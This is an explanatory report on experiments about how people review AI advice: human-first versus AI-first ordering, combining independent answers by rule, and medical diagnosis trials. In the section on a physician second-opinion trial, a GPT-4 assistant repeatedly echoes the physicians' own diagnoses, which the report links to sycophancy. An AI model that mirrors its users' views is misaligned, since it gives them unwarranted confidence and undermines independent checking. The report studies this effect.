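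The average g was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only if people can find out whether the AI was right. However, the 0.30 rests on 24 effects, and no study compared otherwise identical conditions with and without feedback. Feedback in real work can also be one-sided. A claims clerk may hear from customers whose valid claims she refused, but nobody is likely to complain about an invalid claim she paid.

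The most direct update to the 2024 meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. It uses AI agents to find new experiments, extract their results and repeat the analysis. By October 26, 2026, it had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), and worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The average loss therefore persists with generative AI, despite the improvement between 2020 and 2023.

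The second comparison is based on only 171 effects from 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. Their studies can show that people do better with the AI than without it, but not that adding people improves on the AI's own results. The automated method may also introduce errors. When an agent built on a different company's model rechecked samples of 30 papers, its decisions matched 90% of those made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and it found no wrong figures among the extracted results.

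This update also weakens the case for treating creation tasks as special. The AI clearly outperformed people on decision tasks, but the two performed similarly on creation tasks. This is consistent with task type mostly reflecting whether people or the AI perform better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues do not repeat the 2024 claim that human-AI pairs do better at creation.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies of creative tasks, with 8,214 participants. AI and people were about equally creative when working alone (g = −0.05), and people working with AI did somewhat better than people alone (g = 0.27). Most of that gain came from experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The newer GPT-4 was more creative than GPT-3.5 when working alone, but the gain for people working with it was only 0.09 and not clearly different from zero. The ideas people produced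 with AI were also much less varied (g = −0.86), based on only six comparisons.

Holzner and colleagues did not pool comparisons between human-AI pairs and the AI alone, but they cite recent work that found no significant improvement from adding people to AI-generated content. In medicine, Wang and colleagues found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently beat the model alone. A person who helps produce the result therefore does not necessarily improve it.

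### Dividing the task

Both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues give some support to a different design, in which the person and the AI do separate parts of the task. The 2024 meta-analysis had only four such effects, from three experiments, with an average g of 0.22 and a very wide interval (−0.42 to 0.87). The 2026 analysis found better results, compared with the stronger partner alone, when there was some division of labour (p = 0.031). The researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, so this may be a chance finding.

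Two of the 2024 experiments show that people and AI can divide the work of making a decision, as they can with writing a document. In one, physical therapists examined an analysis of each patient, and the AI used their feedback on particular features to produce an assessment. These assessments were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI without their input. In the other, an AI classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person, and people classified the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Dividing the work did not help in the third experiment, in which people edited AI summaries.

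Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that people are better at subtasks that need emotional intelligence or an understanding of context, while AI is better at repetitive, high-volume or data-driven ones. An insurer might therefore have the AI check dates and policy limits, and have a clerk decide whether the customer's account of the accident makes sense. The clerk would then add her own judgement instead of repeating the AI's work.

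An employer can also lose human error checking this way. In the image experiment, nobody looked at the images the AI kept, so no person could catch its mistakes on them. If the insurer needs a human check on every claim, it has to add one for the parts it has given to the AI.

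## Judging a case before or after seeing the AI's answer

Employers can have reviewers judge each case before seeing the AI's answer instead of after, which is one of the cheapest changes they can make to a review process. Experiments outside medicine have produced conflicting results on whether this catches more errors. The AI cannot influence a reviewer's first answer, but it can still influence the one she gives after seeing the AI's.

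### How each order affects the final answer

A border officer might compare travellers' faces with their passport photos while software reports "match" or "mismatch". The software might wrongly report a match for a traveller using someone else's passport.

In the AI-first order, the officer reads "match" before she has looked closely. That answer affects what she looks for, whereas a valuer who sees an estimate first may adjust too little from the number. The officer compares the eyes and jaw, finds them similar, and puts the different ears down to the camera angle. Because she never forms a view that conflicts with the software's answer, nothing prompts her to look again.

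In the human-first order, she studies the faces and enters "mismatch" before the software's answer appears. She can then see that the two answers conflict, and she has to decide which is wrong. She knows her own reasons but not the software's, so she is more likely to keep her own answer. This time she is right to keep it, but with the next traveller she may wrongly enter "mismatch" and keep that answer for the same reason.

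Judging the case first also doesn't protect her when she makes the same mistake as the software. If she enters "match" for the traveller with the borrowed passport, the software's answer seems to confirm her judgement, and she waves him through with more confidence than she had before seeing it.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, measured how much people's first answers limit their response to advice. Students estimated how much of a news article a person had written and how much an AI had generated. They then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from other students and could revise their own. When the advice was further from their first estimate, students were more likely to use it, but those who did closed a smaller share of the gap. People who are badly wrong may therefore move towards good advice but stop well short of it.

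The students gave more weight to ChatGPT than to other students, so answering first does not make people dismiss an AI. But the experiment cannot show which order works better, because every student answered first. The only timing Fu and Hanaki varied was when the students filled in a questionnaire about their beliefs.

### Experiments that compared the two orders

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) gave people a task much like the border officer's. Two of their three experiments tested help on request. In the third, 86 people each judged 120 pairs of faces. They judged 40 pairs without help and 40 with the AI's answer beside the faces. For the other 40, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and then answered again. The AI was a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

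Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the human-first order (93.2%) and the AI-first order (about 92.3%). According to the paper's abstract, delaying or withholding advice could reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. This experiment's detailed results show the reverse if every wrong AI answer is counted, including those that participants never saw because they had made the same mistake.

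| Measure | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched a wrong AI answer, as a share of all decisions | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| Final answers that differed from a right AI answer, as a share of all decisions | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Overreliance rate | 28% | 38% |
| Underreliance rate | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Error detection rate | 72% | 62% |

The last three rows follow from the first two, since the AI was wrong on 7.5% of decisions and right on the rest.

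The abstract reaches a different conclusion because it concentrates on decisions where participants saw the AI's answer. In the human-first order, they saw it only when their own answer differed from it. They switched to a wrong AI answer in 0.90% of all decisions. In another 1.92%, they had already made the same mistake as the AI, so the program showed them nothing and the mistake stood. The AI-first figure of 2.12% includes both kinds of mistake, so it shouldn't be compared with the 0.90% alone.

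The first answers also suggest how much harm the AI did. Before seeing any advice, participants gave the same answer as the AI on 26% of the pairs it got wrong. In the AI-first order the figure was 28%, so seeing the wrong answer first seems to have misled few people. In the human-first order it rose from 26% to 38%, because participants who had correctly disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 16% of the time. Being contradicted by the AI apparently swayed participants more than seeing its answer at the start. However, the AI made only three errors in each set of 40 pairs, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

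Spillner and colleagues found a similar effect when people predicted whether students would graduate. They assigned 152 participants to see the AI's answer first and 146 to answer first. The second group then saw the AI's answer whether or not it agreed with theirs. Answering first raised the odds of ending up with the AI's wrong answer by about 58% (p = 0.001). For example, if people who saw the AI's answer first accepted 40% of its wrong answers, people who answered first would accept about 51%. The paper's abstract reports "no evidence" that answering first reduces overreliance, which understates the finding because overreliance increased by a statistically significant amount.

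People who had already spent time on a case seemed more open to changing their minds. This surprised Spillner and colleagues, because participants who didn't care much about an imaginary student might have been expected to stick to their first answer and ignore the AI. But all participants saw the same four wrong AI answers, and the result might have been different with four other students.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of anchoring on an AI. In its first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. An invented AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and its rating contradicted the witnesses only in the third case. Participants gave their own judgement of high, medium or low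 and, in a separate step, confirmed or changed the AI's rating. One group gave their own judgement first, and the other dealt with the AI's rating first.

In the third case, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already dealt with the AI's wrong rating. The rating still affected the second group, even though it was no longer on the screen when they judged.

The advantage of judging first mostly disappeared at the next step. When the human-first group saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the AI-first group at the same step. The difference was not significant. Only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the AI's wrong rating, but another 67 settled on "medium", which was also wrong. Counting only how many people rejected the AI's answer would therefore make the participants' review look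 much better than it was.

The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer evidence. The AI was wrong in three cases. When the witnesses in those cases pointed to innocence, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had seen the AI's rating. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71 respectively. Seeing the wrong rating moved judgements by about ten points. But once both groups had seen it, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others corrected the AI in all three cases.

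Two other experiments favoured answering first. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who made their own judgment first were less susceptible to misleading advice. In the other, a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen described by Agudo and colleagues, people estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who gave estimates both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were more accurate than those who saw the assessment first.

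### When answering first raises accuracy

For yes-or-no decisions, the effect of changing the order depends on three numbers. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, O the overreliance rate and U the underreliance rate. The reviewer ends up with the right answer when she follows a right AI answer or rejects a wrong one:

accuracy = a × (1 − U) + (1 − a) × (1 − O)

The change from AI-first to human-first is therefore:

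change in accuracy = (1 − a) × fall in O − a × rise in U

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer makes final decisions more accurate only if the AI's error rate times the fall in overreliance is greater than the AI's accuracy times the rise in underreliance. Suppose answering first cuts overreliance by 20 percentage points and raises underreliance by 3. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the accuracy of final decisions changes by 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7 points. If it is right 70% of the time, the change is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 3 = +3.9 points. The two effects cancel when the AI is right about 87% of the time.

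An upgrade to the AI could therefore turn the gain into a loss, but the step might still be worth keeping. With the AI that is right 90% of the time, reviewers catch 2 more errors in every 100 cases but wrongly reject 2.7 more right answers. The step is worthwhile if a missed error does more than 1.35 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. At a border, for example, letting through someone with a borrowed passport may be much worse than delaying an honest traveller for a second check.

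The formula also explains how the face-matching participants became slightly more accurate in the human-first order while catching fewer errors. Overreliance rose by 9.3 points, which lowered accuracy by 0.075 × 9.3 = 0.7 points. Underreliance fell by 1.7 points, which raised it by 0.925 × 1.7 = 1.6 points. The net gain was about 0.9 points, but the higher score would have misled an agency that adopted this order to catch impostors.

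The formula gives too much credit for rejections when there are more than two possible answers. In Agudo and colleagues' study, participants who changed the AI's "high" to "medium" when the right answer was "low" rejected an error without correcting it.

Overreliance can fall sharply with little rise in underreliance only if people get better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Changing what's on the screen often doesn't achieve this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on different ways of displaying AI advice, participants overrode right answers in 20.8% of trials and wrong ones in 9.7%, so overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The displays changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished its good advice from its bad. Answering before seeing the AI's answer will have the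 same limitation if it only makes people more stubborn.

### Why the experiments disagree

The accuracy of people's first answers differed between tasks. Spillner and colleagues' participants were right only 67% of the time before seeing the AI's advice, so they had good reason to doubt themselves. In the face-matching experiment, first answers were right on 89% of the pairs the AI got right but only 74% of those it got wrong. The pairs the AI got wrong were harder for people too, so their first answers were least reliable where they were most needed. But difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because Agudo and colleagues deliberately used easy cases in their second experiment, and the AI's wrong ratings still affected people who had judged those cases well.

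The AI's accuracy affects both the results and how people behave. Kokje and colleagues cite research by Carragher and Hancock in which people adjusted their reliance to an AI's accuracy without being told what it was. If a study reports only accuracy, greater obedience may look like better checking. Spillner and colleagues suggest that answering first improved performance in some earlier studies because it made people agree more often with an AI that was better than they were. If so, accuracy can rise in an experiment even when people catch fewer errors.

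Incentives also differed. Kokje and colleagues promised a bonus to the top 10% of performers, while Spillner and colleagues paid everyone £3. Neither experiment affected real travellers or students, and the mock criminal cases affected no real defendants. Agudo and colleagues modelled their cases on RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons use to predict whether inmates will reoffend. Officials see its assessment first and disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. Participants in the first mock-trial experiment were far more willing to disagree, and only 17% endorsed the AI's wrong rating. Officials with full caseloads may respond to the same assessment very differently from volunteers with three cases.

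Short experiments may miss changes that come with repetition. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people identify the occupations described in 50 short biographies, with the AI's answer visible from the start. Overreliance generally rose by about 1.5 percentage points with every five biographies, or roughly 13 points over the whole series, and people spent less time on later biographies. The study was small, and overreliance did not rise in one of its four groups. Still, people asked to answer before seeing the AI's answer could think carefully about the third case but, by the fiftieth, enter whatever gets them to the AI's answer fastest.

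Whether human-first looks better also depends on what is counted. In the face-matching study, it looks better if we count only the advice people saw, but worse if we count every AI error. In the mock trials, it looks better if we count the judgement people gave before seeing the AI's answer, but shows no clear benefit in the decision they made afterwards. Someone designing a workflow needs to know how people finally decided on every case the AI got wrong. Kokje and colleagues and Spillner and colleagues both found that human-first made those decisions worse.

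Two experiments are not enough to conclude that answering first generally increases overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues found the opposite in 2021, and studies of clinicians raise separate questions about expertise. But unless an employer tests answering first on its own cases, it has no good reason to assume that doing so will catch more errors. The stronger argument for answering first is that it produces a judgement the AI has not influenced, which the employer can use even if the reviewer later changes her mind.

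### Combining independent answers by a rule

Whether the reviewer judges the case before or after seeing the AI's answer, she has to decide whether the AI is right. An employer can avoid this by collecting her answer and the AI's separately and combining them with a fixed rule. She never sees the AI's answer, so it cannot anchor her, and she cannot defend her own answer against it.

This works because agreement between independent answers is evidence that they are right. Suppose the insurer's AI is right on 80 of 100 claims, and a clerk working alone is right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. They will both be right on 56 claims and both wrong on 6, so when they agree, they are right about 90% of the time. They disagree on the other 38, and the AI is right on 24 of those. If the clerk had seen the AI's answers first, she might have agreed with it on 80 or 90 claims, but her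 agreement would have been much weaker evidence that the answers were right.

Berger and colleagues tested a rule of this kind in *Beyond AI advice*. If the first person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer judges the case, and the majority wins. When the people are equally accurate and all errors are independent, the rule's accuracy is:

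h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

Here h is each person's accuracy and a is the AI's. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disputes that the second person settles correctly. For the insurer, the total is 56 + 9.8 + 16.8, or about 83 right decisions, compared with 80 for the AI alone.

The alternative is to show the first clerk the AI's answer and let her decide. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. If the clerk did the same, she would end up with only about 75 right decisions. She would lose most of the benefit of the AI's better judgement because she would stick to her own mistakes.

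The second clerk has to be reasonably good for the rule to help. Under the same assumptions, the rule beats the AI alone only if the square of a clerk's odds of being right is greater than the AI's odds. A clerk who is right 70% of the time has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, which squared is 5.44. With such clerks, the rule stops helping once the AI's accuracy reaches about 84%. Beyond that, the two clerks would outvote the AI too often when it was right.

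Berger and colleagues applied the rule to more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. In all ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Where researchers had also given people explanations of the AI's advice, the rule did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. Those three all involved fake hotel reviews, which people could barely distinguish from real ones.

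Most of the gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received advice kept their own right answer in 80% of such cases. Overall, the rule's error detection rate was about 12 points lower, but its accuracy was still higher because the AI was right 77% of the time. An organisation that cares mainly about catching AI errors could therefore do worse by adopting the rule.

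The rule also requires more labour, because between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset. The insurer would need 38 extra reviews for every 100 claims. Berger and colleagues suggest using the most skilled people as tie-breakers. For example, a senior doctor would see only the cases on which a junior colleague and the AI disagree. Pairing people with a high performer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 17 points compared with giving them AI advice, while pairing them with a low performer reduced it by 1 to 3.3 points.

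The comparison somewhat favours the rule, which uses a second person's judgement while the advice arrangement relies on one person's. Some of the gain may come from the extra person, and a fairer test would also let advised reviewers refer difficult cases to a colleague. Nobody in the reanalysis worked under the rule, because Berger and colleagues calculated the results by pairing answers that people had given alone. In a real office, the first clerk may take less care if she knows that someone else will settle any dispute.

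Agudo and colleagues propose that people decide first, that the AI then warns them of possible mistakes, and that an outside auditor or committee examines any disagreement. Instead of using a majority vote, the insurer could similarly investigate every disputed claim by calling the customer or requesting more documents. If those investigations always found the truth, the insurer would catch 14 of the AI's 20 errors, compared with about 10 under the majority vote. Neither rule catches the other 6, because the clerk and the AI made the same mistake on those claims. To find any of those, the insurer would also have to check a sample of the claims on which the two agree.

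## Timing AI advice in medical diagnosis

Most people in the experiments described so far had no special training in the task. A radiologist is more likely to be right the first time, so she loses less by keeping her first answer. She has a professional reputation to protect and may be less willing to defer to software. Experiments with clinicians have not settled whether it is better to see the AI's advice before or after making a diagnosis. Several of them found problems that have little to do with anchoring on the AI, such as advice that arrives too late to use or a chatbot that repeats the doctor's own opinion.

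### Whether specialists change a recorded diagnosis

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle next to those it scored at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own findings.

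The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice revised only 70 of their 10,560 findings, about 5% of the findings on which the AI disagreed with them. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the figure was 35%. Expertise may explain some of this difference, but the radiologists also had to reopen a long, completed form to change an answer.

Radiologists who saw the AI's output first followed it more, marking 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% in the human-first group. Overall agreement with the AI differed less, at 91% and 89%, but it is a poor measure of how much they followed it. The AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have agreed with it 89% of the time.

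The triangles themselves also affected diagnoses. A finding scored at 59% is practically the same as one scored at 60%, but only the second got a triangle. In the AI-first group, radiologists marked 20% of the findings scored from 55% to 59% as present, and 48% of those scored from 60% to 65%. In the human-first group, the figures were 25% and 40%. Differences between the X-rays are unlikely to explain such a large jump, so whoever sets the threshold for a flag also influences the diagnoses.

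Fogliato and colleagues separately analyzed findings on which they expected radiologists to agree. When the AI was right about these, the AI-first group was right 96% of the time and the human-first group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the AI-first group was right 62% of the time and the human-first group 66%. Because each finding was either present or absent, these last two figures are error detection rates. The human-first group may have caught slightly more errors, but a four-point difference is well within the margin of error for 19 people. By the accuracy trade-off formula, differences of this size cancel out when the AI is right two-thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, so the formula favors AI-first. Overall accuracy was 91% for AI-first and 90% for human-first.

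When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, radiologists in the AI-first group marked it as present 67% of the time, compared with 65% in the human-first group. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The AI-first group also wanted a colleague's opinion more often when they had marked a finding that the AI had not flagged (11% compared with 6%), although these estimates are imprecise. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each dog.

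*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit from answering first. Physicians in the experiment thought aloud while making diagnoses. Some had no AI, some saw its advice alongside the clinical information, and some saw it after making an initial diagnosis. The last group was the most accurate and the best calibrated, meaning their confidence best matched how often they were right. Physicians without AI did worst on both measures.

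Physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were better at telling whether its advice was right. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, whereas the veterinary radiologists mostly kept their original answers.

The difference may have arisen because Yin and colleagues' physicians could compare the AI's reasoning with their own. The radiologists saw only a score and sometimes a triangle, which gave them little reason to reopen a case. Thinking aloud may also have led the physicians to consider advice they would have skipped on a busy shift.

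The difficulty of the case could matter too. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors) diagnosed swallowing disorders from video. Answering before they saw the AI's answer helped them with cases of medium difficulty, because a contradiction from the AI made them reflect. On difficult cases, it could make them less accurate. The researchers attribute this to professional identity, arguing that experts resist an AI that contradicts a diagnosis they have just made because it seems to challenge their authority. Showing the AI's answer from the start provoked less resistance but risked automation bias on simpler cases. Hospitals would struggle to apply this finding because they often learn how difficult a case is only after someone has tried to diagnose it.

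### Noticing that the AI has become unreliable

Hospitals also expect doctors to notice when an AI system breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated a breakdown in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

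Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten sounds, so accuracy on those sounds is also the error detection rate. The participants who classified first gave correct final answers 52% of the time, about chance level, while the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

The human-first group's initial answers had not become significantly less accurate, but the group's final answers were worse than its initial ones. Every switch to the AI's answer in this block replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Both groups still did better than the failing AI, so a hospital that compared them only with the AI would have concluded that review was working.

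The gap between the two groups is uncertain. Scores varied widely among the 24 people in each group, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the last block was about −2 to 27 points. Over all 40 sounds, the two orders did not differ significantly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that answering first did not help than that it did harm.

Participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the human-first group, participants' confidence in their initial answers fell before their trust in the system did, although those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% may have contributed to this. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes.

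The doctors' initial answers could still have revealed the breakdown to someone else. Suppose that these answers are right 75% of the time, regardless of whether the AI is right. They would differ from the AI's answers in 30% of cases if the AI were right 90% of the time, and in 75% of cases if it were always wrong. A hospital that tracked the rate of initial disagreement would therefore see it more than double, even if every doctor ended up following the AI. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once.

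Doctors may also fail to notice when their patients' outcomes contradict the AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 doctors to decide whether to give an invented drug to each of 60 imaginary patients. After each decision, the doctors saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but both groups had the same chance of recovering, 70% with the drug and 20% without it.

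The doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating was 50 for both. The labels looked accurate because the doctors had followed them. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, but only 48% of the others, because fewer of them received the drug. To see that the labels were worthless, a doctor had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients only.

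In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, patients had a 70% chance of recovering with or without the drug. Doctors still treated 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at about 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

These doctors always saw the label before deciding. Asking them to answer first would not have helped, because the label was the only thing that distinguished one patient from another. Real doctors know much more about their patients, and Vinas and colleagues gave participants no hint that the AI might be unproven. The result nevertheless complicates the finding by Berger, Burton and colleagues that people seem to work better with AI when they learn the right answers. These doctors received feedback after every decision, but the AI's labels influenced which treatments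 they tried and therefore what they could learn from the feedback.

### A second opinion that had seen the first

In the X-ray and heart-sound experiments, the AI's answer to a case was the same whether participants saw it before or after giving their own. A chatbot's answer can depend on what the user has already typed, so its advice may differ if the user enters a diagnosis before asking for a second opinion.

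In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 US physicians work through up to six written cases in an hour. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group saw its analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot. Both groups could see a comparison of the two analyses and question the AI before submitting their final answers.

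Physicians averaged 85% when they used the AI first and 82% when they used it after giving their own initial answers, a difference that was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). The second group's initial answers averaged 75%, so consulting the AI improved these physicians' own scores by about 7 points. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians working with it.

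The AI-first group had a clearer advantage on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would most directly affect a patient's care. It scored 8.9 points higher on these (1.1 to 16). Still, the second opinion improved this part of the score in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

However, the second opinion was not independent. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but it received the case and the answers in the same message. In the transcripts, the AI's list of diagnoses often seemed to be influenced by the physician's. To check this, the researchers sampled 29 of the AI's analyses from each group, all about the same two patients.

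In the human-first group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases. The researchers then compared the same physicians' diagnoses with lists the AI had produced when it went first, without seeing those diagnoses. These lists included all three diagnoses in only 3% of cases. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample is small, and the researchers decided on this check after noticing the pattern, but the difference between 48% and 3% is unlikely to be a coincidence.

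The AI was supposed to list five diagnoses. If three were the physician's own, at most two could be new to her, which left less room for one she had overlooked. Seeing her diagnoses repeated could also make her more confident without giving her more reason to be. Agreement between her and the AI would be strong evidence only if neither had seen the other's answer, as in the earlier insurance example. In the second-opinion group, 97% said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their lists of diagnoses.

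Everett and colleagues link the echo to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

Because of the echo, physicians in the second group received AI advice that was different as well as later, probably with fewer new ideas. This difference may explain some of the advantage of AI-first, so the trial cannot show how the order alone affects physicians' judgement.

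Designers can let the physician diagnose first and still keep the AI from echoing her. Software can save her diagnosis, send the AI only the case, and then show her the AI's answer. If she wants a comparison, the software can send the AI both lists in a separate step. A physician using an ordinary chatbot can get much the same protection by starting a new conversation and leaving out her opinion. Everett and colleagues' experience suggests that telling the AI to ignore that opinion is not enough.

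### Advice that arrives after the choice

An AI can analyse an X-ray before the radiologist opens it, but in an emergency room it has to wait for information about the patient, and the team may act before it has enough. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical staff. The participants listened to reports on 12 simulated injured patients and had limited time to decide whether each needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical intervention. For some patients, a screen summarised the information as it came in. For others, it also showed the AI's recommendation at the end of the report.

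Participants often answered first, although nobody required them to. In about half of the 816 decisions, they chose an answer before hearing any results of the physical examination. The AI had a correct recommendation for 306 decisions, but in 103 of these, participants moved on to the next patient before it appeared.

Those who did see a recommendation rarely changed their answer. When a right recommendation contradicted a wrong answer, participants switched to it 15 times and kept their answer 51 times. When a wrong recommendation contradicted a right answer, they switched to it twice and kept their answer 29 times. The late advice therefore rarely misled participants, but it also left most of their mistakes uncorrected.

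Participants were nevertheless right significantly more often with the summary and recommendation than without AI, at about 65% compared with 56%. The recommendations cannot account for all of this difference. Among the final answers that participants chose before the report ended, 64% were right in this condition and 55% with the summary alone, although both screens provided the same kind of information until that point. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore be due to chance.

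An earlier recommendation could influence more decisions, but it would rest on less information and be wrong more often. If the recommendation comes later, the team may already be preparing a transfusion that the patient does not need. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a running summary could help in the meantime, although their experiment did not show that a summary alone significantly improved decisions. A hospital would need to find out when its teams decide before choosing a useful moment for advice.

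### Alerts after a radiologist's decision

Germany's breast screening programme provides evidence from real practice on a more selective kind of second opinion. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague and decide whether to call her back for more tests.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used an AI system made by Vara. If the radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. If she had found the scan suspicious herself, no alert appeared. The table tracks these cases from the AI's rating to diagnosis.

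| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged it normal and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Screening site called the woman back | 541 |
| Further tests confirmed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, while the veterinary radiologists revised their findings after only 5% of disagreements. The design of the two systems may explain some of this difference. The alert appeared for fewer than 1 in 100 women, pointed to a particular place on the scan and required the radiologist to accept or reject it. The veterinary radiologists had 33 scores to consider for every dog and could move on without responding to any of them.

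After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists using the AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists called back about the same share of women with and without the AI. The 204 cancers found after alerts amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the alerts could account for most of the gain. However, more than half of the estimated gain came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that does not always become invasive.

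The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose when to use the AI. It tagged 57% of scans as normal, and radiologists could see these tags before opening the scans. Some read the tagged scans with the AI and switched to other software for the rest. Before adjustment, the detection rates were closer, at 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 6.0 without it. The AI group also recalled more women, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The conclusion that the AI found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on how well the adjustment corrected for the radiologists' choices.

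The tags made this workflow only partly human-first, because a radiologist who opened an untagged scan already knew that the AI had not cleared it. If the AI tags a cancerous scan as normal, the radiologist may look less carefully because of the tag, and no alert will appear to correct the mistake.

Among the tagged scans, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. Automation bias could produce this pattern, but these rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers. The AI group also called back a slightly larger share of the women with tagged scans, which suggests that radiologists were still looking for cancer in them.

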